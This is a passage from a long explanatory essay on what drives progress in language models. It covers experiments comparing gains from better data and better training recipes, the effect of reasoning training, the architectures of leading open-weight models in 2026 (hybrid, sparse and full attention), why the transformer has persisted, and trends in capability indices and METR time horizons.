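An experiment published in September 2026 did almost exactly this. The researchers chose one public training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The first recipe was for GPT-2 and the last was for OLMo-2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. The first dataset was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The last was UltraFineWeb, which draws on far more of the web and uses a trained classifier to select the most useful text.

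The researchers trained every combination of recipe and dataset with 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and some combinations with budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. All the models used the same tokenizer and maximum text length. For each budget, they looked for the best balance between model size and amount of data.

They tested the models on OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy benchmarks that consist mostly of multiple-choice questions, and calculated compute-equivalent gains from the scores. They could not compare the models' losses directly, because each dataset has its own level of difficulty.

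| What changed from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe only | 1.24 | 3.7 |
| Dataset only | 1.51 | 12.0 |
| Both | 1.57 | about 15 |

The total gain from better data was 3.24 times the gain from better recipes. The researchers found that the two kinds of improvement mostly worked independently. At 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, they could explain 88% of the variance in scores by giving each recipe and each dataset a fixed number of points and adding the two. The other 12% reflects combinations that worked unusually well or badly, together with random variation, since they trained each combination only once at that budget.

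But the compute gains don't simply multiply. Multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 gives 44, while changing both the recipe and the data gave a gain of only about 15. If we count the data first, it accounts for a factor of 12.0 and the recipe for a further factor of only 1.25. If we count the recipe first, it accounts for 3.7 and the data for about 4. The data contributes more in both cases, but only slightly more in the second. The combined gain may be smaller than 44 because the best combination matches the old score with so little compute that the newer recipe can't help as much.

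The choice of tests also affects what counts as better data. Models trained on The Pile, which includes medical papers, computer code, patents and legal opinions, did much worse on OLMES than models trained on the older and smaller OpenWebText. OLMES questions are in ordinary English, so a model gets little credit for knowing patents or code. The order might have been reversed on a programming test.

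Scale is a bigger problem. The experiment's largest budget was less than half of what the larger 2017 transformer used. Small models have little capacity, so removing useless text helps them a lot. Large models can absorb much more text of mixed quality, and they need so much of it that strict filtering would mean training them on the same passages many times. The gain from filtering could therefore shrink as models grow. Some recipe changes might also become more valuable with scale or with longer texts, and the experiment would have missed those gains.

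Above all, the researchers warn that newer recipes may matter mainly because they make large training runs possible. As runs grow, the adjustments to the weights can become so large that training fails, or the chips can run out of memory. Much of the work on recipes has gone into preventing such failures. Examples include mixture of experts, changes to where normalization happens, and FlashAttention, which computes attention with less data movement inside the chip. A change that prevents failure at 10²⁵ FLOP may show no gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP, because a run that small would have worked without it.

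The experiment left out savings that appear only when people use a model, such as a smaller KV cache. It also did not test synthetic data or text from new sources, since most of the datasets are selections from the same large web crawl. The researchers tuned the learning rate carefully but few other settings, so they consider the recipe gains more uncertain than their error bars indicate.

### Why the transformer is missing from the comparison

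Every recipe in this experiment uses a transformer. The series starts in 2019, two years after the transformer appeared, so the factor of 3.7 doesn't measure the gain from replacing LSTMs with attention. It covers later changes such as rotary embeddings, newer activation functions and different normalization. It also includes the effects of different optimizers and learning-rate schedules, which aren't part of the architecture.

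This removes most of the apparent conflict with the finding by Gundlach and colleagues that the move from LSTMs to transformers produced the largest gain. They compared designs from before and after that move, while the 2026 experiment included only later designs. Its gain of 3.7 from six years of recipe changes is also consistent with their estimate that improvements that don't depend on scale total less than a factor of 10.

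So data could have contributed more than recipes since 2019 even if the transformer contributed more than anything else since 2012. But the two studies' numbers can't be compared directly, because one study measures loss and the other measures benchmark scores. A better comparison would train LSTMs, Mamba models and hybrids on each year's dataset and test them the same way as the transformers.

Changing the sequence layer today could also help more than the factor of 3.7 suggests. The Olmo hybrid gained a factor of about 1.5 measured by loss on web text and about 2 measured by MMLU. Two such gains would multiply to between 2.3 and 4, comparable to everything the recipes of 2019 to 2025 added in the small experiment.

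### The contribution of reasoning training

None of these experiments includes the training that turns a base model into a reasoning model. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that early reasoning models had a compute-equivalent gain of roughly 10 on benchmarks such as GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH (competition math problems). Davidson and colleagues had earlier estimated that individual improvements made after pretraining usually gave gains of 5 to 30.

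A gain of 10 on science and math questions may not extend to other tasks, because working through the steps helps most on these kinds of problems and a computer can easily check the answers during training. Training compute also excludes the extra compute that reasoning models use to write many more tokens before answering. A model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet may need about 100 times as much compute per question to go from 20% to 80% on a hard math contest.

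In Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, Kaplan compared the losses of OpenAI's models, including GPT-4o and o3, with their capability scores. The scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3 are from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), so they can differ slightly from Epoch AI's own scores. Epoch AI gives o3 about 147.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
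|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ in loss by only 0.002. Cotra and Denain estimate that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year before it began to fall faster in 2026, so this difference represents about a month of progress. But o3 is 22 points ahead in capability. Epoch AI finds that the best models without reasoning training improved by about 6 points a year, and at that rate a 22-point gain would take more than three and a half years.

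GPT-4.5 had better pretraining than GPT-4o but no reasoning training. Its loss was clearly lower than GPT-4o's and its score was 10 points higher, but it scored 12 points below the reasoning model o3. The Claude models show a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Faisal reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. The largest gain came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model.

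These comparisons are strong evidence that capability can rise a long way without any improvement in pretraining loss. They show less clearly how much of the rise came from reinforcement learning alone, because the models also differed in their later training data and in how much they wrote before answering. Ho thinks there is some chance that o3 learned partly from the outputs of GPT-4.5, in which case some of o3's advantage came from GPT-4.5's better pretraining. OpenAI hasn't published the architectures, so nobody outside the company can check that they are the same, but the nearly equal losses make a large architectural improvement in pretraining an unlikely explanation for o3's lead.

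Models with public weights allow a more systematic test. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov analyzed 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each base model's perplexity on recent text that none of the models could have seen in training, then fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its base perplexity and release date. The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores.

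Among models with equally good base perplexity, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress (52%, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%) came from factors that base perplexity doesn't capture. These include reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, but could also include pretraining data that improves useful skills without making ordinary text easier to predict. Every model in the sample was a reasoning model, so the 52% excludes the initial jump from models like GPT-4o to models like o1. Ivanov says the figure may not apply to the leading closed models.

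The other half may not all come from architecture, because base perplexity also improves when developers use more compute, better data or a better optimizer. More compute may explain less of the recent progress than outsiders assumed. According to Faisal's account of Anthropic's disclosures, most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, well below outside estimates.

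Reasoning training also makes it harder to separate data from training. Reinforcement learning needs many tasks, a way to grade the answers and often a simulated website or computer to practice on. Developers can pay experts to write these tasks, as they do for examples used in earlier stages of training. A lab that improves its model by adding 10,000 well-designed programming tasks has improved its data, even though the model learns from them through reinforcement.

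Reinforcement learning also depends on the base model. It can strengthen successful attempts only if the model sometimes succeeds, and a weak base model may never solve a hard problem. The Epoch AI review suggests that reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2, but became very valuable at the scale of GPT-4. So later training could produce o3's 22-point lead over GPT-4o only because pretraining had already reached GPT-4o's level. If the transformer made pretraining at that scale affordable, it deserves some credit for that lead too, even though the sequence layer didn't have to change between the two models.

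## Which architectures do strong models use now, and why has the transformer lasted?

Like OpenAI, the other leading closed labs do not publish the full architectures of their models. The models' prices and speeds fit the common assumption that they are fairly ordinary transformers, but as Yin (2026) notes in *When Architecture Becomes Infrastructure*, that assumption is unconfirmed.

Companies that release a model's weights have to reveal its architecture, because nobody could run the model otherwise. In mid-2026 the best of these open-weight models was only slightly weaker than the best closed ones. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 57.1 on the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 59.9 for Claude Fable 5 and 58.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

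### Eleven leading open models

*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists the designs of 11 of the strongest open-weight models as of September 22, 2026. Three of the 11 are Qwen models from Alibaba, where the researchers work.

In the table, full attention uses every earlier token, sliding-window attention uses only the most recent ones, sparse attention uses a selection of them, and compressed attention uses a condensed record of the text. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) is a fixed-memory layer related to Gated DeltaNet.

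| Model | Parameters (active per token) | Sequence layers |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | 3 KDA for each full attention layer |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 2.4 trillion (95 billion) | 3 Gated DeltaNet for each full attention layer |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 3 Gated DeltaNet for each full attention layer |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 176 billion (6 billion) | 3 Gated DeltaNet for each sparse attention layer |
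| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion (18 billion) | 34 KDA and 11 sparse attention |
| GLM-5.3 | 744 billion (40 billion) | Sparse attention |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | Two kinds of compressed attention |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion (8 billion when reading, 16 billion when writing) | Compressed sparse attention with sliding windows |
| MiniMax-M3 | 428 billion (23 billion) | 3 full attention and 57 sparse attention |
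| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1.02 trillion (42 billion) | 10 full attention and 60 sliding-window |
| K2-Horizon | 375 billion (23 billion) | Full attention |

All eleven of these models use attention. Five are hybrids that also have fixed-memory layers, five reduce what attention reads or stores, and only K2-Horizon uses full attention in every layer. Their designs differ much less in the rest of the network, where ten of the eleven are mixtures of experts that use between about 1% and 6% of their parameters for each token.

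Tan and colleagues also classified 58 open designs released since 2022. They counted no hybrids among the 6 designs from 2022 and 2023, 9 among the 25 from 2024 and 2025, and 17 among the 27 from 2026. But they call a model a hybrid even if it only mixes two kinds of attention. Counting only models with fixed-memory layers lowers the last two figures to 6 of 25 and 9 of 27, so the move away from attention has been slower than it appears from the full hybrid counts.

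### What the new designs save

In September 2025, Alibaba released Qwen3-Next with three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer, and it has kept that ratio through Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8. Moonshot tried the same ratio in a smaller model, Kimi Linear, before using it in K3. Other companies use even less attention. Yin reports that Ant Group's Ling 2.5, with a trillion parameters, has seven fixed-memory layers for each attention layer, and that Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS has about eight Mamba-2 layers for each. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 also combines Mamba with full attention.

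The main saving is in the KV cache, which only the attention layers need. Only 24 of Kimi K3's 93 layers use attention, so its cache grows about a quarter as fast as it would if all 93 did. Ant Group says Ling 2.5 generates text more than three times as fast as its predecessor once the text passes 32,000 tokens.

Moonshot's announcement of K3 makes a broader claim, an improvement of about 2.5 times in "overall scaling efficiency" over Kimi K2 (Kimi, 2026). That figure combines the effects of the new sequence layer (KDA), a new way for layers to draw on the output of earlier layers, a sparser mixture of experts, and better data and training. It is an upper limit on KDA's contribution only if none of the other changes did harm, and KDA's share could be much smaller.

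Sparse attention instead keeps a record of every token but reads only part of that record. In DeepSeek's version, a small extra network scores all the earlier tokens, and the main attention reads only those with the highest scores. Zhipu AI's GLM-5 combines this method with multi-head latent attention, which stores a compressed version of each token's keys and values. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 save more computation by sharing one selection of tokens across several layers.

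DeepSeek-V4 also compresses along the length of the text. It combines coarse summaries of the whole text with detailed access to nearby tokens. Yin says this cuts the compute and cache for million-token texts to a fraction of what the previous model needed. DeepSeek reported that V4-Pro fixed 80.6% of the software bugs in the SWE-bench Verified test, 0.2 points behind Claude Opus 4.6.

Companies also combine these methods, and none seems committed to one on principle. In August 2026 Zhipu released GLM-5.3 with sparse attention in every layer and GLM-5.3-Flash with mostly KDA layers. That month Alibaba released one Qwen3.8 model that pairs Gated DeltaNet with full attention and another that pairs it with sparse attention.

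At the start of 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax's M2.5 still used full attention in every layer. The companies accepted the higher computing demands in order to get reliable reasoning over long texts. Moonshot has since switched to a hybrid architecture and MiniMax to sparse attention.

The newest strong model with full attention is K2-Horizon, from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. It is unrelated to Kimi K2, despite its name. *K2-Horizon* (2026) lists 61 layers, each with 8 sets of keys and values of dimension 128. At 2 bytes per number, the cache takes about 250 kB per token. A text of 512,000 tokens, the longest used in training, therefore needs about 128 GB, which is more than one H100 chip can hold.

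### MiniMax changes course twice

The Chinese company MiniMax has tried all three approaches in flagship models. MiniMax-Text-01 (January 2025) and M1 (June 2025) had seven layers of Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention, for each layer of ordinary attention. Linear attention drops softmax, so it can work with a memory of fixed size. M2 (October 2025) went back to full attention in all 62 layers. M3 (June 2026) uses sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers.

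Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explained the return to full attention in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*. The main problem was finding out which abilities a model lost when it used layers that need less compute. When MiniMax developed Text-01, the hybrid did as well as full attention on the standard tests of the time, including MMLU. But at a larger scale it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, in which a model has to connect several pieces of information.

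MiniMax then built a test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. But the company didn't know whether good results on that test would still predict good performance in real use with an even larger model, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses that no test had found. Sun adds that data and architecture interact, so the same experiment could give opposite answers on last month's training data and this month's.

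There were practical problems too. M1's reinforcement learning ran into serious trouble with numerical precision. In theory, linear attention becomes cheaper than full attention once a text is longer than a few thousand tokens, but Sun lists three things that MiniMax would have had to solve to come close to that:

- Linear attention is more sensitive to rounding, so it is harder to store its memory in a cheap low-precision format.
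- Servers save work through prefix caching, which reuses stored results when a new request begins with the same text as an old one. A KV cache has a separate entry for each token, so the server can reuse any shared beginning. A fixed memory blends the tokens together, so the server has to have saved a copy at the right point.
- Many servers also use speculative decoding, in which a cheap model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them all at once. If the main model rejects some, an attention layer just deletes their entries, while a fixed memory has to return to an earlier state.

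Sun thought all three problems were solvable and said MiniMax was still working on efficient attention. *Trouble in LA LA Land* (2025), a post by a developer of hybrid models, recalls that within days people online had decided efficient attention was dead, though MiniMax had not said so.

MiniMax gave no figures for the hybrid's weakness in multi-hop reasoning. The figures in its technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), come from a different experiment, in which the company replaced some of M2's full attention with sliding windows.

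| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Finding the most common words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Finding the most common words in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translating from a rare language with the help of a textbook | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| Customer service for a telephone company | 32.5 | 21.0 |
| Customer service for a shop | 62.3 | 67.5 |

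The last three rows are from versions that MiniMax had also trained on worked examples. A developer who looked only at MMLU and the shorter word-finding test would have seen no reason to keep full attention. Most of the drop in performance appeared in long texts and in agent tasks, where a model takes many steps and its text grows long. Even there, the results were mixed.

This experiment is weaker evidence against sliding windows than it looks, because MiniMax converted models that had already been trained with full attention. Sun says that some attention heads learn early in pretraining to look things up across the whole text, and that later training could hardly change this. A model trained with sliding windows from the start may learn to do these lookups in its few full-attention layers. Sun points readers to Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss, which use sliding windows. MiMo-V2.6-Pro,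 one of the eleven leading open models, uses them in 60 of its 70 layers.

### How M3 gets by with less attention

*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method MiniMax uses in M3. A small index scores every earlier token by how relevant it seems to the current one. The method divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens, ranks each block by its highest-scoring token, and keeps 16 blocks, always including the current block. Ordinary attention then reads only those blocks, which hold at most 2,048 tokens in total.

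For a text of N tokens, the paper's formulas give the following number of operations in one layer of its test model:

full attention: 2 × 64 × 128 × N² = 16,384 N²

sparse attention: 4 × 128 × N² + 4 × 64 × 128 × 2,048 × N

Here 64 is the number of query heads, 4 is the number of groups that choose their own blocks, and 128 is the length of the vectors. (For the index vectors, this length is an assumption that reproduces the paper's result.) With a million tokens, sparse attention needs 28.4 times fewer operations. About 89% of the remaining operations are the index's search, which still compares every token with every earlier one, so the work still grows with the square of the text's length. In practice, MiniMax's software read a million-token prompt 14.2 times as fast and generated text 7.6 times as fast.

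Lai and colleagues trained models with 109 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active, on 3 trillion tokens. The model that used sparse attention from the start scored 67.2 on MMLU, compared with 67.0 for the full-attention model. On the RULER tests at 32,000 tokens, it scored 77.5, compared with 75.0. In another run, they converted a full-attention model to sparse attention for the last 400 billion tokens. After extra training on long texts, the converted model scored 72.1 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, and the full-attention model scored 72.0.

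Conversion worked this time, although it had failed with sliding windows. A likely reason is that a sliding-window layer can't attend to distant tokens, while a sparse layer can attend to any token its index selects. However, the speed figures are for a million tokens, and the longest quality tests used 128,000. MiniMax's experience suggests that a weakness could still appear at longer lengths.

### Similar results from different designs

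Yin observes that hybrids, sparse models and full-attention models are mixed together on the leaderboards, and concludes that architecture now improves efficiency, while capability comes from training. K2-Horizon's results fit this. Its developers compared it with four other open models, including GLM-5.2 and MiniMax-M3, which use sparse attention, and Nvidia's hybrid Nemotron 3 Ultra. K2-Horizon came first or second on most of the coding and agent tests, and beat all four at using software tools over many steps. It did worse on expert-level science questions.

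These comparisons can't measure the effect of the architecture, because the models also differ in size, data and later training. K2-Horizon's family, for example, trained on about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text. If a hybrid design had cut the compute needed by a third, differences like these could easily hide that saving. Leaderboards also leave out every design that a company tried and abandoned. The comparisons do show that a model can be competitive with any of these designs, and that none is so much better that it makes up for weaker data or training.

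Yin's division between efficiency and capability is also less sharp than it sounds. A lab with a fixed budget can use the compute it saves on attention to train a larger model or let the model practice on longer tasks. Yin accepts that the two are linked through the budget.

Nearly everyone adopts a design change that has a large effect. The K2-Horizon team trained two mid-sized models on the same 22 trillion tokens. One was an ordinary dense model with 32 billion parameters. The other was a mixture of experts that used about 5 billion parameters per token and had a related change to its attention layers. It matched the dense model or came within a few points of it on every benchmark. This may be why almost all leading models use mixtures of experts but still differ in their sequence layers, where controlled tests have found smaller or less consistent gains.

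### When does a modified transformer stop being one?

It isn't obvious whether a model is still a transformer if three quarters of its attention layers have been replaced. The AI researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush have a public bet that may depend on the answer. According to Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like model" still holds "the state-of-the-art position" in "most benchmarked tasks" in natural language processing on January 1, 2027.

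The bet was still open in early December 2026. Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, put the transformer's chances at 64% in April 2026. A similar question, opened in May 2024 on the forecasting site Metaculus, stood at 98% in October 2025, with 19 forecasters. Both numbers are old, and they may differ partly because of different definitions of a transformer.

Another Manifold question, about artificial general intelligence, shows how much the definition of a transformer matters. *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* counts a model as a transformer if attention layers move most of the information between positions, and it accepts linear attention. Kimi K3 qualifies because KDA is a form of linear attention. If only softmax attention counted, K3 would not qualify, because only 24 of its 93 layers use it.

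That definition might exclude hybrids that consist mostly of Mamba-2 layers, because researchers usually call Mamba-2 a state space model. Yet Mamba-2 can also be written as attention without softmax, which makes it a close relative of the linear attention that the definition accepts. The definition could therefore classify two similar models differently mainly because their inventors chose different names.

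A more useful test is whether a model keeps a separate record of each token that it can look up later. This record, the KV cache, gives attention its advantage in copying and recall. A model that didn't keep one in any layer would clearly not be a transformer, but all eleven leading open models do. The answer is still a matter of degree, since K2-Horizon keeps the record in all of its layers and K3 in about a quarter of them.

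By this standard, Frankle looks likely to win. But the best closed models score higher than the open ones, and their makers don't publish the designs. Unless the labs say more, a strict judge of the bet would have to assume that those models are transformers too.

### Chips and software that suit attention

Sara Hooker argued in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea often succeeds because it suits the computers and software of its day, whether or not it is the best idea. Neural networks are one of her examples. Researchers had worked out the main ideas by the 1980s, but the networks did poorly until the 2010s, when people began to train them on graphics chips made for video games.

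The transformer consists mostly of large matrix multiplications, which suit graphics chips much better than the LSTM's step-by-step processing did. Chip designers then improve their products for the models people already use. Etched took this to an extreme by designing a chip specifically for transformers.

The transformer's fit with the hardware was partly deliberate, though "lottery" suggests luck. Its inventors set out to avoid step-by-step processing. Later designers have also adapted their architectures to the hardware. Yin points out that Mamba-2 is less flexible than the original Mamba in exchange for faster training on the same chips. If designers can also rework a rival to use matrix multiplication, the hardware hinders some ideas but not every alternative to attention.

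Software may be the transformer's bigger advantage today. Engineers have spent years making attention fast, and a new kind of layer starts without that work. Moonshot found that KDA did not work with the usual prefix caching methods, so it wrote its own and contributed it to vLLM, a widely used program for running models.

Moonshot's prices show why this was necessary. It charges $3.00 per million tokens of new input and $0.30 when the input is already in the cache, and says that more than 90% of the input in coding work comes from the cache. At 90%, the average price is $0.57, less than a fifth of what the input would cost without caching. A layer that halved the computation but couldn't use the cache would still cost these customers more.

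MiniMax avoided much of this work by staying close to ordinary attention. Lai and colleagues say they chose sparse attention with softmax partly to reuse as much existing software and hardware as possible. This is one reason even the replacements for full attention tend to resemble it.

This advantage may be shrinking, because AI models can now do some of the engineering. Moonshot says that an early version of K3 did most of the team's work optimizing kernels, the small programs that run each operation on a chip, late in the model's development. If a model can write fast software for a new layer in days, the initial lack of such software is a smaller disadvantage.

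### The cost of proving a rival

A lab that wants to replace attention needs to know that the new design will work in its largest model, and small experiments can't show that. MiniMax's hybrid passed its small tests, but its weakness appeared later. Sun also says that getting statistically reliable results on harder tasks takes far more compute, which is a problem for researchers who study efficient attention because they are short of compute.

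A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each active parameter and each token. M2 has 9.8 billion active parameters and trained on 29.2 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about

6 × (9.8 × 10⁹) × (29.2 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Training a rival architecture to the same point would take about as much compute again, and a fair test might need several attempts to find suitable settings. Even a trial of one trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²² FLOP, not far below the largest run in the xLSTM study. MiniMax tested sliding windows in several trials of hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens before rejecting the approach.

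A lab that adopts a new design also risks losing months to its competitors if the design fails in a way that shows up only after release. That loss could outweigh the third or half of its compute that the lab may save if the design works, so a cautious lab could reasonably stay with attention even if it thought the new design was probably better.

Converting an existing model takes less compute than training a new one. Lai and colleagues tested sparse attention this way with 400 billion tokens, about 13% of the 3 trillion in a full training run. Tan and colleagues describe several methods that identify which attention layers a trained transformer can do without and replace them. But conversion works only if the new layer can take over from an old one while the rest of the network stays the same, so it favors designs close to the transformer.

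### Is research stuck in a local minimum?

Llion Jones, one of the transformer's eight inventors and a founder of Sakana AI, thinks the field is stuck in a local minimum. In optimization, a search that accepts only small improvements can get stuck at a point where every small change makes things worse, even though a much better solution exists farther away.

Jones compares the present with the years before 2017, when researchers kept publishing small improvements to recurrent networks. The transformer soon made most of that work irrelevant, and Jones suspects that today's small improvements to the transformer will become irrelevant too. In Jones's view, competition and pressure from investors push researchers toward safe projects with quick results. A new design also has to be far better than the transformer, because a slight improvement doesn't justify giving up the tools and experience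 people have built around it.

People have tried rivals to the transformer, but none has replaced it. Yin recalls that when Mamba, RWKV and RetNet each appeared in 2023 or 2024, people predicted that the transformer era was ending. MiniMax built two generations of large models mostly from linear attention before it went back to full attention. These were serious, expensive attempts by people who wanted them to succeed.

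Later models also support the reply. In five of the eleven best open models, about three quarters of the sequence layers use fixed memory instead of attention. Moonshot moved from full attention in K2.5 to a hybrid in K3 within months. Labs seem able to change the sequence layer when they expect to gain from it, and they have kept some attention because models without it are bad at recall.

This is a weaker answer to Jones's broader complaint, which is about the whole approach and not just one layer. Mamba, RWKV, RetNet and the hybrids all learn by predicting the next token, stack similar layers, and run on the same chips. None of these experiments would have fairly tested a design that needed a different kind of training or hardware. Its supporters also couldn't start by converting a trained transformer, so they would have to pay for a full-scale test before they had much evidence that the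 design worked.

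## Has the capability trend held through past changes of method?

Nobody has tried a radically different design at full scale, but labs have changed how they train models, and the trend changed when they did. The ECI and the time horizon began rising faster in 2024. Pretraining loss at OpenAI barely moved for almost three years and then fell steeply in 2026.

### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is the most thorough test of the first speed-up. It covers four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several math benchmarks, and an index built from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2.

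The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each record, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. A flexible curve can fit almost any past data, so they judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. For the ECI, they began with models released up to June 2024, used each curve to predict scores over the next six months, and measured the error. Then they added one more model and repeated the process.

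Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on every measure except WeirdML. The best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The two-line fit also relies on hindsight, because a forecaster in June 2024 could not have drawn a line for reasoning models, which did not exist yet.

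The label "reasoning" covers several changes that came within a few months of each other. Labs trained models with more reinforcement learning, and the models wrote out their reasoning and used more compute on each answer. The trend can't show how much each change contributed.

WeirdML may be an exception because it gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that labs have not been training for. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a modest speed-up could have gone unnoticed. The other three measures consist mostly of programming and math, where a computer can check the answers. Progress may have sped up less in work that is harder to grade.

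The ECI has continued to rise quickly. Ivanov cites Epoch AI's estimate that the best score rises by 16.6 points a year. At that pace, the 20-point rise from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 should take 14 or 15 months. The models came out 14 months apart, in June 2024 and August 2025.

### How fast time horizons have grown

METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold each year. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay about a later METR update, puts the doubling time for recent models at about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth each year.

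Individual models show a similar pace. The newsletter Understanding AI lists horizons of 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The horizon grew 18-fold in those 14 months, or one doubling every 3.4 months.

The 12-hour estimate is shaky, as METR (2026) showed in March. The set has only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Excluding the public tasks, about 15% of the set, cut the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a handful of long public tasks in AI research. METR also recalculated the estimate as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and it fell to 9 hours even though the altered data showed better performance. The fitted curve has a fixed shape, so failures on easy tasks make it slope more gently, and a gentler curve reaches 50% at a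 longer task.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. Using 7 hours 11 minutes instead of 12 hours raises the doubling time since o1 from 3.4 months to 4.1, still much shorter than seven months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. An untested possibility is that METR's most skilled people did the hardest tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they should and could make the doubling time wrong too.

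The uneven scale that Fithian found can explain some of the early speed-up but not the later pace. For AI models, tasks that take people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult, so a small improvement can carry a model through the whole range. Progress would seem to speed up there even if the rate of improvement were steady. But o1 was already past that range in December 2024, and horizons kept doubling every three to four months.

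### OpenAI's loss was almost flat until 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published figures that put pretraining loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.90 for the reasoning model o3, which was released two years after GPT-4 (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). Mowshowitz sees little difference in pretraining even between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from training after pretraining and the move to reasoning models.

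The loss then fell to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI had not released by November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Perplexity fell from 2.48 for GPT-4 to 2.14 for Astra.

Cotra and Denain left out the unreleased model and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before that date and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as about four to ten.

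### Why did the loss start to fall faster?

gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, that the simplest explanation is that OpenAI's pretraining work had been delayed.

gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its researchers kept finding improvements, and that once it solved the problem, it could apply those improvements together and use the large stock of compute that had built up in the meantime. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman similarly described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and criticizes METR's report for leaving it out.

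GPT-4.5 gives this explanation some support. In early 2025 it already had a much lower loss than GPT-4, yet o3 came out later with a higher loss than GPT-4.5. The flat stretch therefore partly reflects OpenAI's choice of base models, not only what it was able to train.

If the work was just late, the average rate over the whole period is a better guide than the rate before or after the break. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, loss fell by about 0.15, or 0.04 a year, which is about twice the rate before the break and a quarter of the rate after it. In that case, the steep fall should also end when the backlog runs out. The unreleased model's lower loss suggests that the backlog had not run out by November.

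Another possibility is that AI models have begun to speed up pretraining research. OpenAI's post allows for a much larger effect later, describing an "avalanche" of pretraining advances as conceivable as soon as 2027. Larger training runs could also explain the fall. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute in place of dates. Without those figures, nobody outside OpenAI can separate the effect of more compute from that of a better recipe.

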